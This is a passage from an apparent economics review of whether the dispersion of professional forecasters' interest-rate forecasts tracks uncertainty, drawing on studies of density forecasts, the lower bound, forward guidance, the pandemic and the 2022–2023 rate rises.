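The model makes one testable prediction, that the variance of the interest rate over time is larger than σ². In the twelve-month figures, the variance is smaller than σ² for Argentina, Chile, China, India and Venezuela. In all of these except India, the average forecast's error was even larger than the standard deviation of the rate, so forecasting the whole period's average rate every month would have been more accurate. Nobody knew that average in advance, but the model assumes that forecasters know the long-run rate. The correlation across countries does not depend on the model, which is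 best read as an explanation of how such a correlation could arise.

### What country averages leave open

Analysts mostly use dispersion to follow one country from month to month, and averages over 28 years can't show whether it works for that. Imagine two countries, each with one calm year and one turbulent year:

| | Dispersion, calm year | Uncertainty, calm year | Dispersion, turbulent year | Uncertainty, turbulent year |
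|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Country 2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Average dispersion and average uncertainty are both three times as high in country 2 as in country 1, but within each country dispersion falls when uncertainty rises. During the pandemic, policy rates near zero held dispersion down while uncertainty was very high, which suggests that this problem can occur in practice.

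The number of countries also overstates the amount of evidence. Forecasters in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have all been predicting the same short-term rate since 1999, when those countries adopted the euro.

Forecast errors are also larger than dispersion. At twelve months, the average US forecast missed by 1.45 percentage points, while dispersion averaged 0.40. With the squared error as the variance of common shocks in the Lahiri–Sheng identity, dispersion accounts for about 7% of total uncertainty. The ratio of error to dispersion runs from 1.5 in Turkey to more than 5 in Thailand and Indonesia, so an analyst cannot correct for the gap by multiplying dispersion by the same number in every country. The right multiplier for a given country may also change from one decade to another.

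Finally, errors are an imperfect measure of uncertainty. They include every crisis that happened and none that nearly did.

### Tests with density forecasts

Density forecasts allow a more direct test because they record how unsure forecasters were at the time. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used a quarterly US survey that asked for both point and density forecasts. They matched 3,378 pairs in which the same person had given both for the same target. The targets were annual growth in gross national product (GNP) at current prices and in its price index, between 1969 and 1981. They then compared the dispersion of the point forecasts with the average standard deviation of the individual densities:

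| Quarters to the end of the target year | GNP: dispersion | GNP: width of densities | GNP: correlation | Prices: dispersion | Prices: width of densities | Prices: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 3½ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2½ | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1½ | 0.37 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.29 |

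Across years, four of the eight correlations between the two measures are positive and statistically significant at the 10% level, and the other four are indistinguishable from zero. Each correlation uses only 10 to 13 annual observations. The levels of the two measures are more informative. Between the shortest and longest horizons, dispersion tripled for GNP and doubled for prices, but the width of the densities hardly changed. Dispersion also varied much more from year to year than the width did. Dispersion generally understated uncertainty, especially at short horizons, and Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) kept this conclusion in the published article of the same title.

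Part of the gap at short horizons may come from the questionnaire. Respondents had to assign their probabilities to ranges one percentage point wide. Someone who divided them equally between two neighbouring ranges would have a standard deviation of 0.58 in these calculations, even if they were actually much more certain.

Lahiri and Sheng tested their identity with later density forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), they found that the reliability of dispersion depends on the stability of the economy and the length of the forecast horizon, as the identity implies. In *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (2017), Rich and Tracy found that dispersion and uncertainty moved together to a meaningful degree only when volatility was low, which is when analysts need the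 measure least.

Rich and Tracy studied one-year-ahead forecasts from 1999 to 2014 in the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks about euro area inflation, growth and unemployment and receives about 50 responses a quarter. For each person and quarter, they measured disagreement as the average distance between that person's point forecast and everyone else's, and uncertainty as the interquartile range of the person's own density forecast. Disagreement was positively related to uncertainty but explained little of its variation, and the relationship did not hold once they controlled for permanent differences between people and for changes that affected the whole panel. Measuring disagreement by the distance between whole density forecasts gave a somewhat stronger relationship, which explained just over 8% of the variation.

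Disagreement varied mostly over time, jumping for nearly everyone in the financial crisis, while uncertainty varied mostly between respondents, some of whom gave wide densities year after year and others narrow ones. Uncertainty rose less than disagreement in the crisis, then remained high among the less confident half of the panel.

These results are strong evidence that a forecaster whose forecast differs from the others is not necessarily unsure of it. They are weaker evidence on whether the panel as a whole is less sure when dispersion is high, because controlling for changes that affect every forecaster removes the variation needed to answer that question. Studies of whole panels have had mixed results. Rich and Tracy cite Abel and colleagues (2016), who found no meaningful link in the same euro area survey, and Boero and colleagues, who found little connection in a Bank of England survey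 at first, then a strong positive correlation once the data included the financial crisis. A single crisis that raises both dispersion and uncertainty can produce such a correlation even if the two are largely unrelated at other times.

All these tests concern growth, inflation or unemployment. Policy rates may behave differently, because a central bank chooses them, moves them in quarter-point steps and often announces its intentions. There seems to be no published test comparing dispersion with individual forecasters' uncertainty about the policy rate. The natural data for one are the federal funds rate densities in the New York Fed's surveys. Diercks, Tanaka and Cordova (2025), in *Asymmetric Monetary Policy Expectations*, collected the published densities by hand from the survey reports since 2011. They studied how lopsided the distributions were and left most other statistics to later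 research. The published densities are averages across firms, and the test would need each firm's own.

They found that forecasts in the Blue Chip survey followed the rate that dealers thought most likely much more closely than the average over all the rates that dealers thought possible. The dispersion of Blue Chip forecasts therefore probably reflects how much forecasters differ on the most likely rate.

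### Forecasters who follow the crowd or avoid it

Published forecasts may also differ from what forecasters believe. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested that when little can be known about the future, many people would rather "share in common errors than risk making eccentric errors". Being wrong alone may hurt an economist's reputation more than being wrong with everyone else. If this motive grows stronger in uncertain times, dispersion will fall as uncertainty rises.

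Other incentives make forecasts differ more. If clients and newspapers reward only the most accurate forecaster of the year, a forecaster who repeats the consensus shares any win with many others. One who makes a bolder forecast is less likely to be right but wins alone if it is correct. A small firm with little reputation to lose may find that gamble attractive, whereas a large bank may not.

The effect on dispersion is easy to calculate. Suppose each forecaster publishes

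published forecast = m + k × (private forecast − m)

where m is the panel's mean. Herding means that k is below 1, and exaggeration that it is above 1. Published dispersion is k times the true dispersion, while the mean and its error stay the same. If k never changes, movements in dispersion are still informative. But if true dispersion doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 points while nervous forecasters cut k from 1 to 0.5, published dispersion stays at 0.20.

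Herding is hard to prove from the forecasts alone. In Cukierman and Lustenberger's model, honest forecasters also bunch together when their private information gets worse, because they rightly rely on it less. Evidence of exaggeration is just as ambiguous. Rich and Tracy found that respondents whose forecasts were further from the rest were less accurate and later made larger revisions. Deliberate boldness would produce this pattern, but so would a noisy model or a misread inflation report.

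Comparing surveys might show whether concern for reputation leads banks to bunch their forecasts. Consensus Economics prints forecasters' names, while the New York Fed publishes only summaries. If the same banks gave more tightly bunched forecasts to Consensus Economics, reputation would be the likely reason. The comparison would have to account for the two surveys asking about different interest rates.

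### Adding the common shocks back

Dispersion misses the common part of uncertainty, so Istrefi and Mouabbi (2017), in *Subjective Interest Rate Uncertainty and the Macroeconomy*, estimated that part and added it. They used Consensus Economics forecasts three months ahead for nine rich countries, with data starting as early as 1993 and ending in 2015. Following the Lahiri–Sheng identity, their measure, U, is the sum of D, the square of dispersion, and V, the variance of the average forecast's error. They estimated V month by month with a stochastic volatility model, in which the typical size of errors drifts randomly over time. Each month's estimate uses only errors that forecasters could already have seen.

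For short-term rates, D made up roughly a fifth to two fifths of U on average. Its correlation with U over time was nonetheless high. For ten-year bond yields the results were much less even:

| | Correlation of D with U, short-term rate | Correlation of D with U, ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Germany | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| France | 0.87 | 0.97 |
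| United Kingdom | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Italy | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Canada | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Spain | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Sweden | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The first column is the best evidence that dispersion tracks uncertainty about short-term rates within a country. Some of the correlation is automatic because D is part of U, but this overlap alone does not guarantee a high correlation, as the 0.17 for German bond yields shows. Still, three months is a short horizon, and it would be risky to assume the same holds at two years.

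The remedy also has weaknesses. V depends on past errors, so it rises only after forecasts start to go wrong. If a war broke out this week and threatened energy supplies, V would not change until the resulting errors appeared. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Istrefi and Mouabbi's average V for the US short-term rate is about 0.07, whereas Cukierman and Lustenberger's squared error for the same horizon is 0.28. The two figures cover somewhat different years, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

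Istrefi and Mouabbi then asked whether the uncertainty they measured affects the economy. Consensus Economics collects its forecasts early in the month, before statistics on that month's production or employment come out. They therefore assumed that uncertainty can affect the economy within the month but not the other way round. After a very large rise (four standard deviations) in uncertainty about short-term rates, US industrial production fell by about 1.7% within a year and took more than two years to recover. Across the nine countries and both interest rates, the fall ranged from 0.4% to 3.8%.

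They also separated the two components. After a jump in disagreement, economies weakened at once and recovered quickly. After a jump in V, they weakened more slowly, but the decline was deeper on average and lasted longer. The part of uncertainty that dispersion leaves out may therefore do more damage. But the timing of the survey does not establish causation, because early signs of a recession could both make forecasters less sure about interest rates and lead firms to cut production.

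### Option prices and newspaper counts

Uncertainty can also be measured without forecasters, from the prices of interest rate options. An interest rate option pays its holder if a market rate ends up above or below a chosen level. An analyst can use the prices of options for many levels to work out the implied probability of each range of rates. Suppose a contract that pays one dollar if the rate is above 4.0% costs 60 cents, and one that pays a dollar if it is above 4.5% costs 35 cents. Ignoring interest, these prices imply a 25% probability that the rate will end up between the two levels. The standard deviation of the resulting distribution measures uncertainty. Michael Bauer, Aeimit Lakdawala and Philippe Mueller built a well-known series of this kind from options on Eurodollar futures, which are contracts tied to the rate on dollar deposits held outside the United States. Bundick and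 Herriford (2017), in *How Do FOMC Projections Affect Policy Uncertainty?*, used options on the same rate to study the effect of the Federal Reserve's published projections.

Option prices reflect the common shocks that dispersion misses. Investors who all expect 4% but fear an energy crisis will pay more for protection against other outcomes, which widens the distribution even though their forecasts are identical. Option prices are also available daily. Their main flaw is that they include a risk premium. If investors think a very high rate has a 20% chance but would suffer badly from it, they may pay 25 cents for a contract that is worth 20 cents on average. Uncertainty then appears to rise when investors only become more anxious about the same risks. Diercks and colleagues point out that separating expectations from risk premia takes additional assumptions, which surveys do not require.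 The Eurodollar rate also moves with worries about the health of banks, which may be unrelated to the policy rate.

Newspaper-based indices count articles that mention uncertainty together with monetary policy. Istrefi and Mouabbi compared their US measure with Baker, Bloom and Davis's newspaper-based index and with the VIX. The VIX uses option prices to measure expected stock market volatility. In early 2002, after the Federal Reserve had cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in less than two years, Istrefi and Mouabbi's measure and the newspaper index were both high, while the VIX and the other measures they examined were not. Their measure and the newspaper index diverged once the policy rate had fallen to nearly zero.

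A count of newspaper articles can reflect uncertainty about bond purchases, the choice of a new chairman or the central bank's independence, which may not affect three-month rate forecasts. But it has no horizon or unit, so a reading twice as high does not mean the range of likely rates is twice as wide. It also depends on what editors find newsworthy. A dispute about the central bank's independence may get weeks of coverage without changing anyone's view of the next decision, and election news may crowd out coverage of a real increase in uncertainty.

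A recent comparison suggests that dispersion is correlated with these other measures, although it concerns growth forecasts rather than interest rates. In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) measured the spread of Federal Reserve policymakers' published projections for economic growth, excluding the three highest and three lowest. This spread had a correlation of 0.58 with the dispersion of professional forecasters' growth forecasts, 0.51 with a newspaper index of economic policy uncertainty and 0.42 with the VIX. Sorting quarters by the spread separated periods of high uncertainty from periods of low uncertainty, but did not separate quarters in which the consensus growth forecast turned out too high from those in which it turned out too low.

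Ortiz and Rodrigo found that a different kind of disagreement was related to the direction of the error in growth forecasts. They used an index that scores the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings for language typical of formal dissents, and so picks up disagreement that does not appear in the vote. In quarters with little such language (an index below the median), growth fell short of the consensus forecast by 0.7 percentage points on average. In the other quarters, it beat the forecast by 0.5 points. They suggest that the minutes record different readings of the same data, whereas the spread of projections mostly reflects how hard growth is to predict at the time. If rate forecasts behave in the same way, a wide spread is a reason to expect larger errors around the consensus path, but does not indicate whether rates will be above or below it.

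## Near-zero interest rates, 2008 to 2021: low dispersion in uncertain times

Forecasters usually disagree more in recessions, but the increase is smaller for interest rates than for growth. In *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009) measured disagreement by the interquartile range of Consensus Economics forecasts for the G7 economies from October 1989 to October 2006. In recessions, disagreement about growth was 44% higher than at other times, while disagreement about interest rates was about 20% higher.

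Disagreement about interest rates was greater when rates were high and when central banks were changing them quickly. It was 41% lower under independent central banks, whereas disagreement about growth, unemployment and other measures of economic activity was only 5% to 20% lower. Several countries made their central banks independent in the 1990s, when inflation and interest rates were falling anyway, so the 41% may partly reflect other changes of that decade. But the difference remained statistically significant after Dovern and colleagues controlled for the level and volatility of rates and the state of the economy.

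If disagreement follows the level of interest rates, it should be low when rates are near zero, even in a recession. Japan was an early example. In this table, 1 is each country's own average over the whole period:

| | Growth, in recessions | Interest rates, in recessions | Growth, after 1998 | Interest rates, after 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.62 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| United Kingdom | 1.53 | 1.45 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
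| Japan | 1.18 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.47 |

Japanese short-term rates were close to zero for much of the time after 2000. Forecasters' disagreement about these rates after 1998 was less than half its average, although their disagreement about growth was slightly above average. Japan was also the only one of the seven countries where forecasters disagreed less about interest rates in recessions than in booms.

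### The autumn of 2008

The Federal Reserve's target for its policy rate was 2% when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and a range of zero to 0.25% three months later. Istrefi and Mouabbi's measure of uncertainty about short-term rates, which adds the variance of common shocks to squared dispersion, jumped during the crisis in most of the countries they studied. US dispersion very probably rose too, because it usually moved closely with the combined measure. The jump alone does not prove that forecasters disagreed more, since the rate cuts could have surprised all of them equally. But they could disagree about many things, including how fast the Federal Reserve would cut and whether it would stop at 1%, as it had in 2003.

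The increase was short-lived in the United States. Uncertainty about short-term rates was low there from the end of 2008, and in the euro area from the middle of 2013, according to a Banque de France (2017) summary of the same research. Yet the US economy was still shrinking at the end of 2008, and unemployment kept rising until it reached 10% in October 2009.

### How a floor under interest rates hides disagreement

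Cash pays no interest, so if a central bank pushed its rate far below zero, people would take their money out of banks. This limit on rate cuts is known as the lower bound. The ECB and the Swedish and Japanese central banks later went slightly below zero, but the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England never did. The lower bound brings rate forecasts closer together even if forecasters disagree about the economy as much as ever.

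Suppose each of five forecasters works out what interest rate the economy will call for, and forecasts zero if the answer is negative:

| | Rates the economy calls for (%) | Standard deviation | Published forecasts (%) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 |
| Recession | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 | 1.41 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |
| Deep recession | −8, −6, −4, −2, 0 | 2.83 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

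In the deep recession, forecasters disagree twice as much about what the economy needs as in normal times, but the dispersion of their rate forecasts is zero because they all forecast a rate of zero, whether they expect a mild slump or a depression. Near the lower bound, dispersion mostly depends on how many forecasters are optimistic enough to expect a rate rise, and how large a rise they expect.

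The lower bound should matter most at short horizons. In early 2009, hardly anyone expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates within three months, but a rise within two years seemed quite possible.

### Naming a date

Central banks also reduced dispersion by announcing that rates would stay low, a practice known as forward guidance. In December 2008, the Federal Reserve said it expected exceptionally low rates "for some time". In August 2011, it gave a date for the first time, saying such rates were likely at least through mid-2013. It moved the date to late 2014 in January 2012 and to mid-2015 that September. In December 2012, it replaced the date with economic conditions, saying rates would stay near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, projected inflation was no higher than 2.5% and long-term inflation expectations remained stable.

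Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2018), in *Forward guidance and heterogeneous beliefs*, traced the effect in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. While the Federal Reserve's statements were vague about timing, forecasters agreed closely only about interest rates in the next quarter. After the Federal Reserve named a date, the interquartile range of forecasts one and two years ahead fell to its lowest level since at least 1982.

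US rates had been at the lower bound for more than two and a half years by then, so the bound alone cannot explain why dispersion fell when it did. The announcement probably explains the timing, though perhaps not entirely. The debt crisis in Europe and a dispute over the US government's borrowing limit had worsened the economic outlook that summer, which would have led forecasters to expect a later first rate rise even without the announcement.

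### Agreement about rates, disagreement about the reason

An announcement that rates will stay near zero for two years can be good or bad news. The central bank may be promising to keep rates low even after the economy has recovered, which should encourage people to spend now, or it may be predicting that the economy will stay weak that long. Economists call the first kind of guidance Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, and the second Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi.

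Suppose the central bank says that it expects to keep its rate at zero for eight quarters. A forecaster who interprets this as a promise may conclude that the slump will last six quarters and that the central bank will keep the rate at zero for two more as extra stimulus. A forecaster who interprets it as a prediction concludes that the slump will last eight quarters. Both forecast a rate of zero for eight quarters, so dispersion is zero, although they disagree about the economy and the central bank's reaction function.

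Andrade and colleagues looked for both interpretations in the surveys that followed the three announcements with dates. They classed forecasters as optimists if they had revised their two-year forecasts of inflation and consumption growth by more than the average, and as pessimists if both revisions were below average. They also estimated a Taylor rule, a formula linking the interest rate to inflation and economic activity, from the same survey's forecasts before the crisis. This gave them the change in the interest rate that each forecaster's new economic outlook would normally have implied. The average revisions, in percentage points, were:

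| Survey | Group | Share of panel | Consumption growth | Inflation | Interest rate | Interest rate implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Optimists | 19% | +0.32 | +0.19 | −0.41 | +0.35 |
| | Pessimists | 29% | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Early 2012 | Optimists | 22% | +0.79 | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.86 |
| | Pessimists | 23% | +0.13 | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| Late 2012 | Optimists | 36% | +0.20 | +0.19 | −0.04 | +0.23 |
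| | Pessimists | 24% | −0.26 | −0.32 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

In late 2011, both groups cut their interest rate forecasts by about 0.4 points. The pessimists' cut matched what the rule implied for the weaker economy they expected. The optimists expected a stronger economy, for which the rule implied a rise of 0.35 points, so they seem to have believed the Federal Reserve would keep rates lower than usual for such an economy.

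The table makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Sorting forecasters by their inflation and consumption forecasts guarantees that the rule will imply higher rates for the optimists. By late 2012 the pessimists' rate forecasts probably had little room left to fall, so the gap between their forecasts and the rule may only reflect the lower bound. The optimists did not raise their rate forecasts, which is more informative, but this does not show whether the guidance made them optimistic or whether they were optimistic for other reasons and believed the Federal Reserve. The groups are also small, because the whole survey has only about 40 respondents.

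The change over time is harder to dismiss. Between early 2009 and the summer of 2011, when rates were already near zero, optimists who raised their inflation forecasts tended to raise their rate forecasts too, with a correlation of 0.41. After the Federal Reserve named a date, the correlation was −0.26, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero but clearly lower than 0.41. Among pessimists, the correlation remained positive.

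From August 2011, forecasters also disagreed more about inflation and consumption two years ahead than their disagreement about interest rates would have implied before the crisis. Andrade and colleagues checked five measures of macroeconomic uncertainty and found no clear sign that a general rise in uncertainty was responsible.

They also built a model to show why the two interpretations matter for policy. People who hear a promise spend more, but this is partly offset by people who hear a gloomy prediction and spend less. If only a few people are pessimistic, it can make sense for the central bank to promise an even longer period of low rates, so that those who believe the promise spend more. If many are pessimistic, a longer promise does harm, because they conclude that the slump will last even longer. A central bank that judged its guidance only by the dispersion of rate forecasts would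 conclude in both cases that the guidance had worked completely.

In the model, the disagreement shows up in the forecasts when the slump ends. In the eight-quarter example, suppose the economy recovers after six quarters. The forecaster who believed in a promise still expects two more quarters at zero, while the other now has reason to expect an immediate rise. Dispersion could therefore jump because of good economic news, even though the two have disagreed about the central bank for a year and a half.

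### Which kinds of guidance reduced disagreement

The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that guidance naming a date works better than a vague statement. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* using data up to 2016 for the United States, Canada, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the euro area. They included only periods when the policy rate was 1% or lower, which largely separates the effect of guidance from that of low rates. They measured disagreement as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of forecasts of three-month interest rates three months ahead. They also measured how much two-year government bond yields moved in the hour before and the hour after the release of economic statistics that differed from expectations.

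| Kind of guidance | Disagreement about rates | Response of bond yields to news |
|---|---|---|
| No date or conditions | no significant change | no significant change |
| Date up to 18 months away | no significant change | larger |
| Date more than 18 months away | about half as large | about three quarters smaller |
| Tied to economic conditions | about a third smaller | more than three quarters smaller |

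Without guidance, disagreement averaged 0.226 percentage points, which is already less than one ordinary quarter-point move. A distant date reduced it by 0.116 points.

If the central bank has settled what it will do, news about jobs or inflation should have little effect on expected interest rates. Guidance with a distant date did make bond yields respond less to news, but guidance with a near date made them respond more, even though disagreement among forecasters hardly changed. Someone looking only at the dispersion of forecasts would have wrongly concluded that guidance with a near date had little effect.

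Ehrmann and colleagues suggest that the reason is how investors learn from market prices. Bond prices normally reflect many investors' private information. Guidance gives investors a better starting point, so they rely less on their own information when they trade, and prices become less informative. When guidance is weak, this loss of information can outweigh what the guidance adds, leaving investors less sure about future rates and more responsive to public news, but the loss hardly matters when guidance is strong because little uncertainty remains.

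The finding behind this explanation may be fragile, and Campbell (2019) urges caution about it in *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"*. When Ehrmann and colleagues extended the data to 2018, guidance with a near date no longer increased the response to news if the central bank was also buying bonds. The results for distant dates come mostly from the United States, so they may partly reflect other features of the Federal Reserve or the US economy in those years.

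Uncertainty fell in the euro area in 2013, and low interest rates seem a more likely explanation than the ECB's guidance. The ECB began giving guidance that July but set no date, saying only that it expected low rates "for an extended period of time". Guidance of this kind had no measurable effect on disagreement.

### Policymakers disagreed more than forecasters

Crump and colleagues found that, between 2012 and 2014, Federal Reserve policymakers' projections for two years ahead had much the same median as primary dealers' forecasts but varied considerably more.

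Some of the policymakers' disagreement was about how much further the economy could recover. In September 2014, when US unemployment was 6.1%, one policymaker put its normal long-run level at 6% and another at 5%. The first would have thought the recovery nearly complete and wanted to raise rates soon, while the second would have seen reason to wait. Even when the committee was divided, private forecasters could agree with one another if they all expected it to settle on its middle view. They would then all be wrong in the same direction if new members shifted that view.

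The dots also show that policymakers can disagree about future rates even when the policy rate is near zero. In the San Francisco Fed's index, the dots were further apart before the first rate rise in December 2015 than afterwards. Before that rise, most policymakers expected rates to go up within two years, so they could disagree about when and how fast. In 2020, hardly any expected a rise within the projection period.

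### The pandemic

In March 2020, the Federal Reserve cut its rate from just over 1.5% to nearly zero in two emergency decisions. According to the BIS, US forecasters' disagreement about short-term rates rose when the pandemic broke out, then fell quickly once central banks stressed that they would keep rates low to support economies under lockdown.

The Federal Reserve skipped its March 2020 projections. In June, all 17 policymakers projected a federal funds rate of 0.125%, the midpoint of the current target range, for the end of 2020 and the end of 2021. For the end of 2022, 15 projected the same rate, one projected 0.375% and one projected 1.125%.

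Their projections for the economy varied much more, from −10.0% to −4.2% for growth in 2020 and from 7% to 14% for unemployment at the end of the year. When the San Francisco Fed charted disagreement about the economic outlook over time, it cut off the vertical axis because the values for 2020 were so large. Much as in the earlier example of a deep recession, a policymaker who expected 7% unemployment and one who expected 14% could both conclude that the rate should be as low as possible.

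By the end of 2022, the Federal Reserve had raised its rate to between 4.25% and 4.50%. The June 2020 dots compare with the actual rates as follows, in per cent and percentage points:

| | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dot | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Dispersion | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Actual rate (midpoint) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 4.375 |
| Error of the average dot | 0 | 0 | 4.18 |

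For the end of 2022, the error was about 17 times the dispersion, and even the highest dot was 3.25 percentage points too low. Nearly all of the dispersion came from that one dot, and the interquartile range was zero.

The error came mostly from misjudging the economy. The median projection for inflation in 2022 was 1.7%, but prices rose by more than 5%. The economy's rapid reopening, shortages of goods and workers, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed inflation up. These were common shocks in the Lahiri–Sheng identity, so no amount of disagreement in June 2020 would have measured them.

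### Was uncertainty about interest rates really low?

The BIS takes the low disagreement after the 2008 crisis as a sign that uncertainty about policy rates was low. This seems right for rates over the next few quarters. All 17 policymakers correctly forecast the rate for the end of 2020 and the end of 2021. Despite the uncertain economic outlook, a bank deciding in June 2020 how to fund itself for the next year could safely have relied on the consensus, but a family choosing between a fixed-rate mortgage and one whose rate would change after two years could not have.

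Istrefi and Mouabbi's combined measure supports the BIS's reading, since it also fell to its lowest levels in many countries once rates were near zero and central banks had introduced guidance. The measure includes common shocks, so its fall cannot be due only to forecasters clustering around the same number. But it covers only the next three months, and it estimates common shocks from past forecast errors, which become tiny when a central bank leaves its rate unchanged for years, whatever the risk of a large rise later.

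Uncertainty about monetary policy can also be high when uncertainty about the policy rate is low. The Banque de France attributes the high readings of the US newspaper index after 2008 to uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, the timing of the first rate rise, and the "taper tantrum" of 2013, when bond yields jumped after the Federal Reserve suggested it might buy fewer bonds. Once the policy rate could fall no further, central banks relied more on other tools, which forecasts of short-term rates do not cover.

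Even for the policy rate, dispersion can fail to reflect a risk that all forecasters recognise. Near the lower bound, almost all the risk is that rates will rise. Suppose every forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the rate will still be zero in two years and a 20% chance that it will be 2%. They will all forecast zero if they report the most likely rate, or 0.4% if they report the average, so dispersion is zero either way. Yet each forecaster's own distribution has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

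The large error for 2022 does not show how uncertain policymakers or forecasters should have been in June 2020. A rate above 4% may have been a remote possibility that happened to occur, or a serious risk that nearly everyone overlooked. Density forecasts from that month would at least show how much probability forecasters assigned to a rate well above zero by the end of 2022.

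## The rate rises of 2022 and 2023 and the wait for the first cut

The Federal Reserve began raising its policy rate in March 2022 and stopped in July 2023, when the target range reached 5.25% to 5.50%. The ECB began raising rates in July 2022. With inflation far above target, almost everyone expected rates to rise, but US rate forecasts for two years ahead differed more than at any time in the previous ten years.

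### Three months ahead and twelve months ahead

The BIS compared disagreement about short-term rates at the two horizons that Consensus Economics offers. Disagreement twelve months ahead began to grow in 2021, as inflation surged. From mid-2022 the two horizons moved in opposite directions, and in late 2023 they changed places:

| | Disagreement 3 months ahead | Disagreement 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
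| From mid-2022 | fell | kept rising |
| From late 2023 | jumped | fell in the United States, stable in Europe |

The first pattern suggests that forecasters agreed about the pace of the next few rises but not about what would follow them. As rates approached their expected peak, few moves were left within three months, so there was little to disagree about. A twelve-month forecast also depends on how high the peak is, how long the central bank stays there and how fast it then cuts. Suppose the policy rate is 4.50% and three forecasters all expect 5.00% in three months:

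| | Expected peak (%) | After the peak | Forecast for 12 months ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 5.00 | no cuts within the year | 5.00 |
| Forecaster 2 | 5.00 | cuts of one point | 4.00 |
| Forecaster 3 | 6.00 | cuts of one point | 5.00 |

Forecasters 1 and 2 agree about the peak but differ by one percentage point at twelve months, while Forecasters 1 and 3 give the same twelve-month forecast despite peaks one percentage point apart. The rise in twelve-month dispersion after mid-2022 therefore can't be attributed to disagreement about the peak alone. Some of it probably came from forecasters who expected a recession and early cuts.

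In late 2023, the debate turned to when the first cut would come, and the BIS attributes the jump in forecast dispersion at the three-month horizon to this shift. Some forecasters expected a cut within three months and others did not.

But disagreement about timing should also have raised dispersion at twelve months, as it does in the earlier start-date example. In the United States dispersion fell at that horizon, so forecasters must have agreed more about something else. Those who expected a later first cut may have expected the Federal Reserve to catch up by cutting faster, or those who had expected further rises may have stopped expecting them. Forecasts at only two horizons are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

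Some of the jump at three months may have occurred without anyone changing their mind, because an existing disagreement came within the three-month horizon. Suppose that since mid-2023 half the panel had expected the first cut in March 2024 and half in September 2024. In June 2023, a three-month forecast reached only as far as September 2023, so everyone forecast no change. In January 2024, it reached April, and the two halves' forecasts were a quarter point apart.

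### Which side the outliers are on

The BIS also looked at skewness, which measures whether the forecasts furthest from the mean lie mostly above or below it. In the notation used for dispersion,

skewness = [ (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − m)³ ] / d³

Unlike squaring, cubing keeps the sign of each forecast's distance from the mean. If four forecasters expect 5.00% and one expects 6.00%, dispersion is 0.40 points and skewness is +1.5. If the fifth expects 4.00% instead, dispersion is still 0.40 points but skewness is −1.5. An investor worried about higher rates would want to know which of the two panels produced the dispersion.

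In the BIS's data, skewness was positive in 2021, before the rate rises began, and stayed positive for most of the next three years. It turned negative in the months before March 2024, as some forecasters expected deep cuts within the next quarter.

The BIS takes positive skewness to mean that a greater proportion of forecasters expected higher rates than the average. Usually the opposite is true. In the first example only one forecaster in five is above the average, but by a wide margin. Skewness shows where the minority is, and this can be misleading near a turning point. Suppose each forecaster expects either no change or a quarter-point cut:

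| Share expecting a cut | Average expected change (basis points) | Dispersion (basis points) | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 | 10 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 80% | −20 | 10 | +1.5 |

As more forecasters expect a cut, the average forecast falls but skewness rises, because those who expect no change become the minority. Someone who took positive skewness as a sign of upward risk would become more worried about high rates just as most forecasters came to expect a cut.

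The positive skewness of 2021 can also be explained by policy rates being near zero. Forecasters could differ upwards but hardly downwards, so any disagreement would have produced it. The BIS interprets the skewness as a sign that respondents saw a large risk of higher rates. They may well have, but skewness across point forecasts, like dispersion, measures how forecasts differ, not the risks that each respondent saw.

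### Different outlooks or different reaction functions?

*Why Do Forecasters Disagree about Their Monetary Policy Expectations?* (Arunima Sinha, Giorgio Topa and Francisco Torralba, New York Fed, 2023) examines whether the wider dispersion of rate forecasts from 2022 came from disagreement about the economy or about the Federal Reserve's reaction function. It uses individual answers to the New York Fed's survey of primary dealers, which link each dealer's rate forecasts to that dealer's economic forecasts.

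They assumed that every dealer uses a simple version of the Taylor rule:

expected policy rate = expected long-run rate + α × expected core inflation + β × expected unemployment

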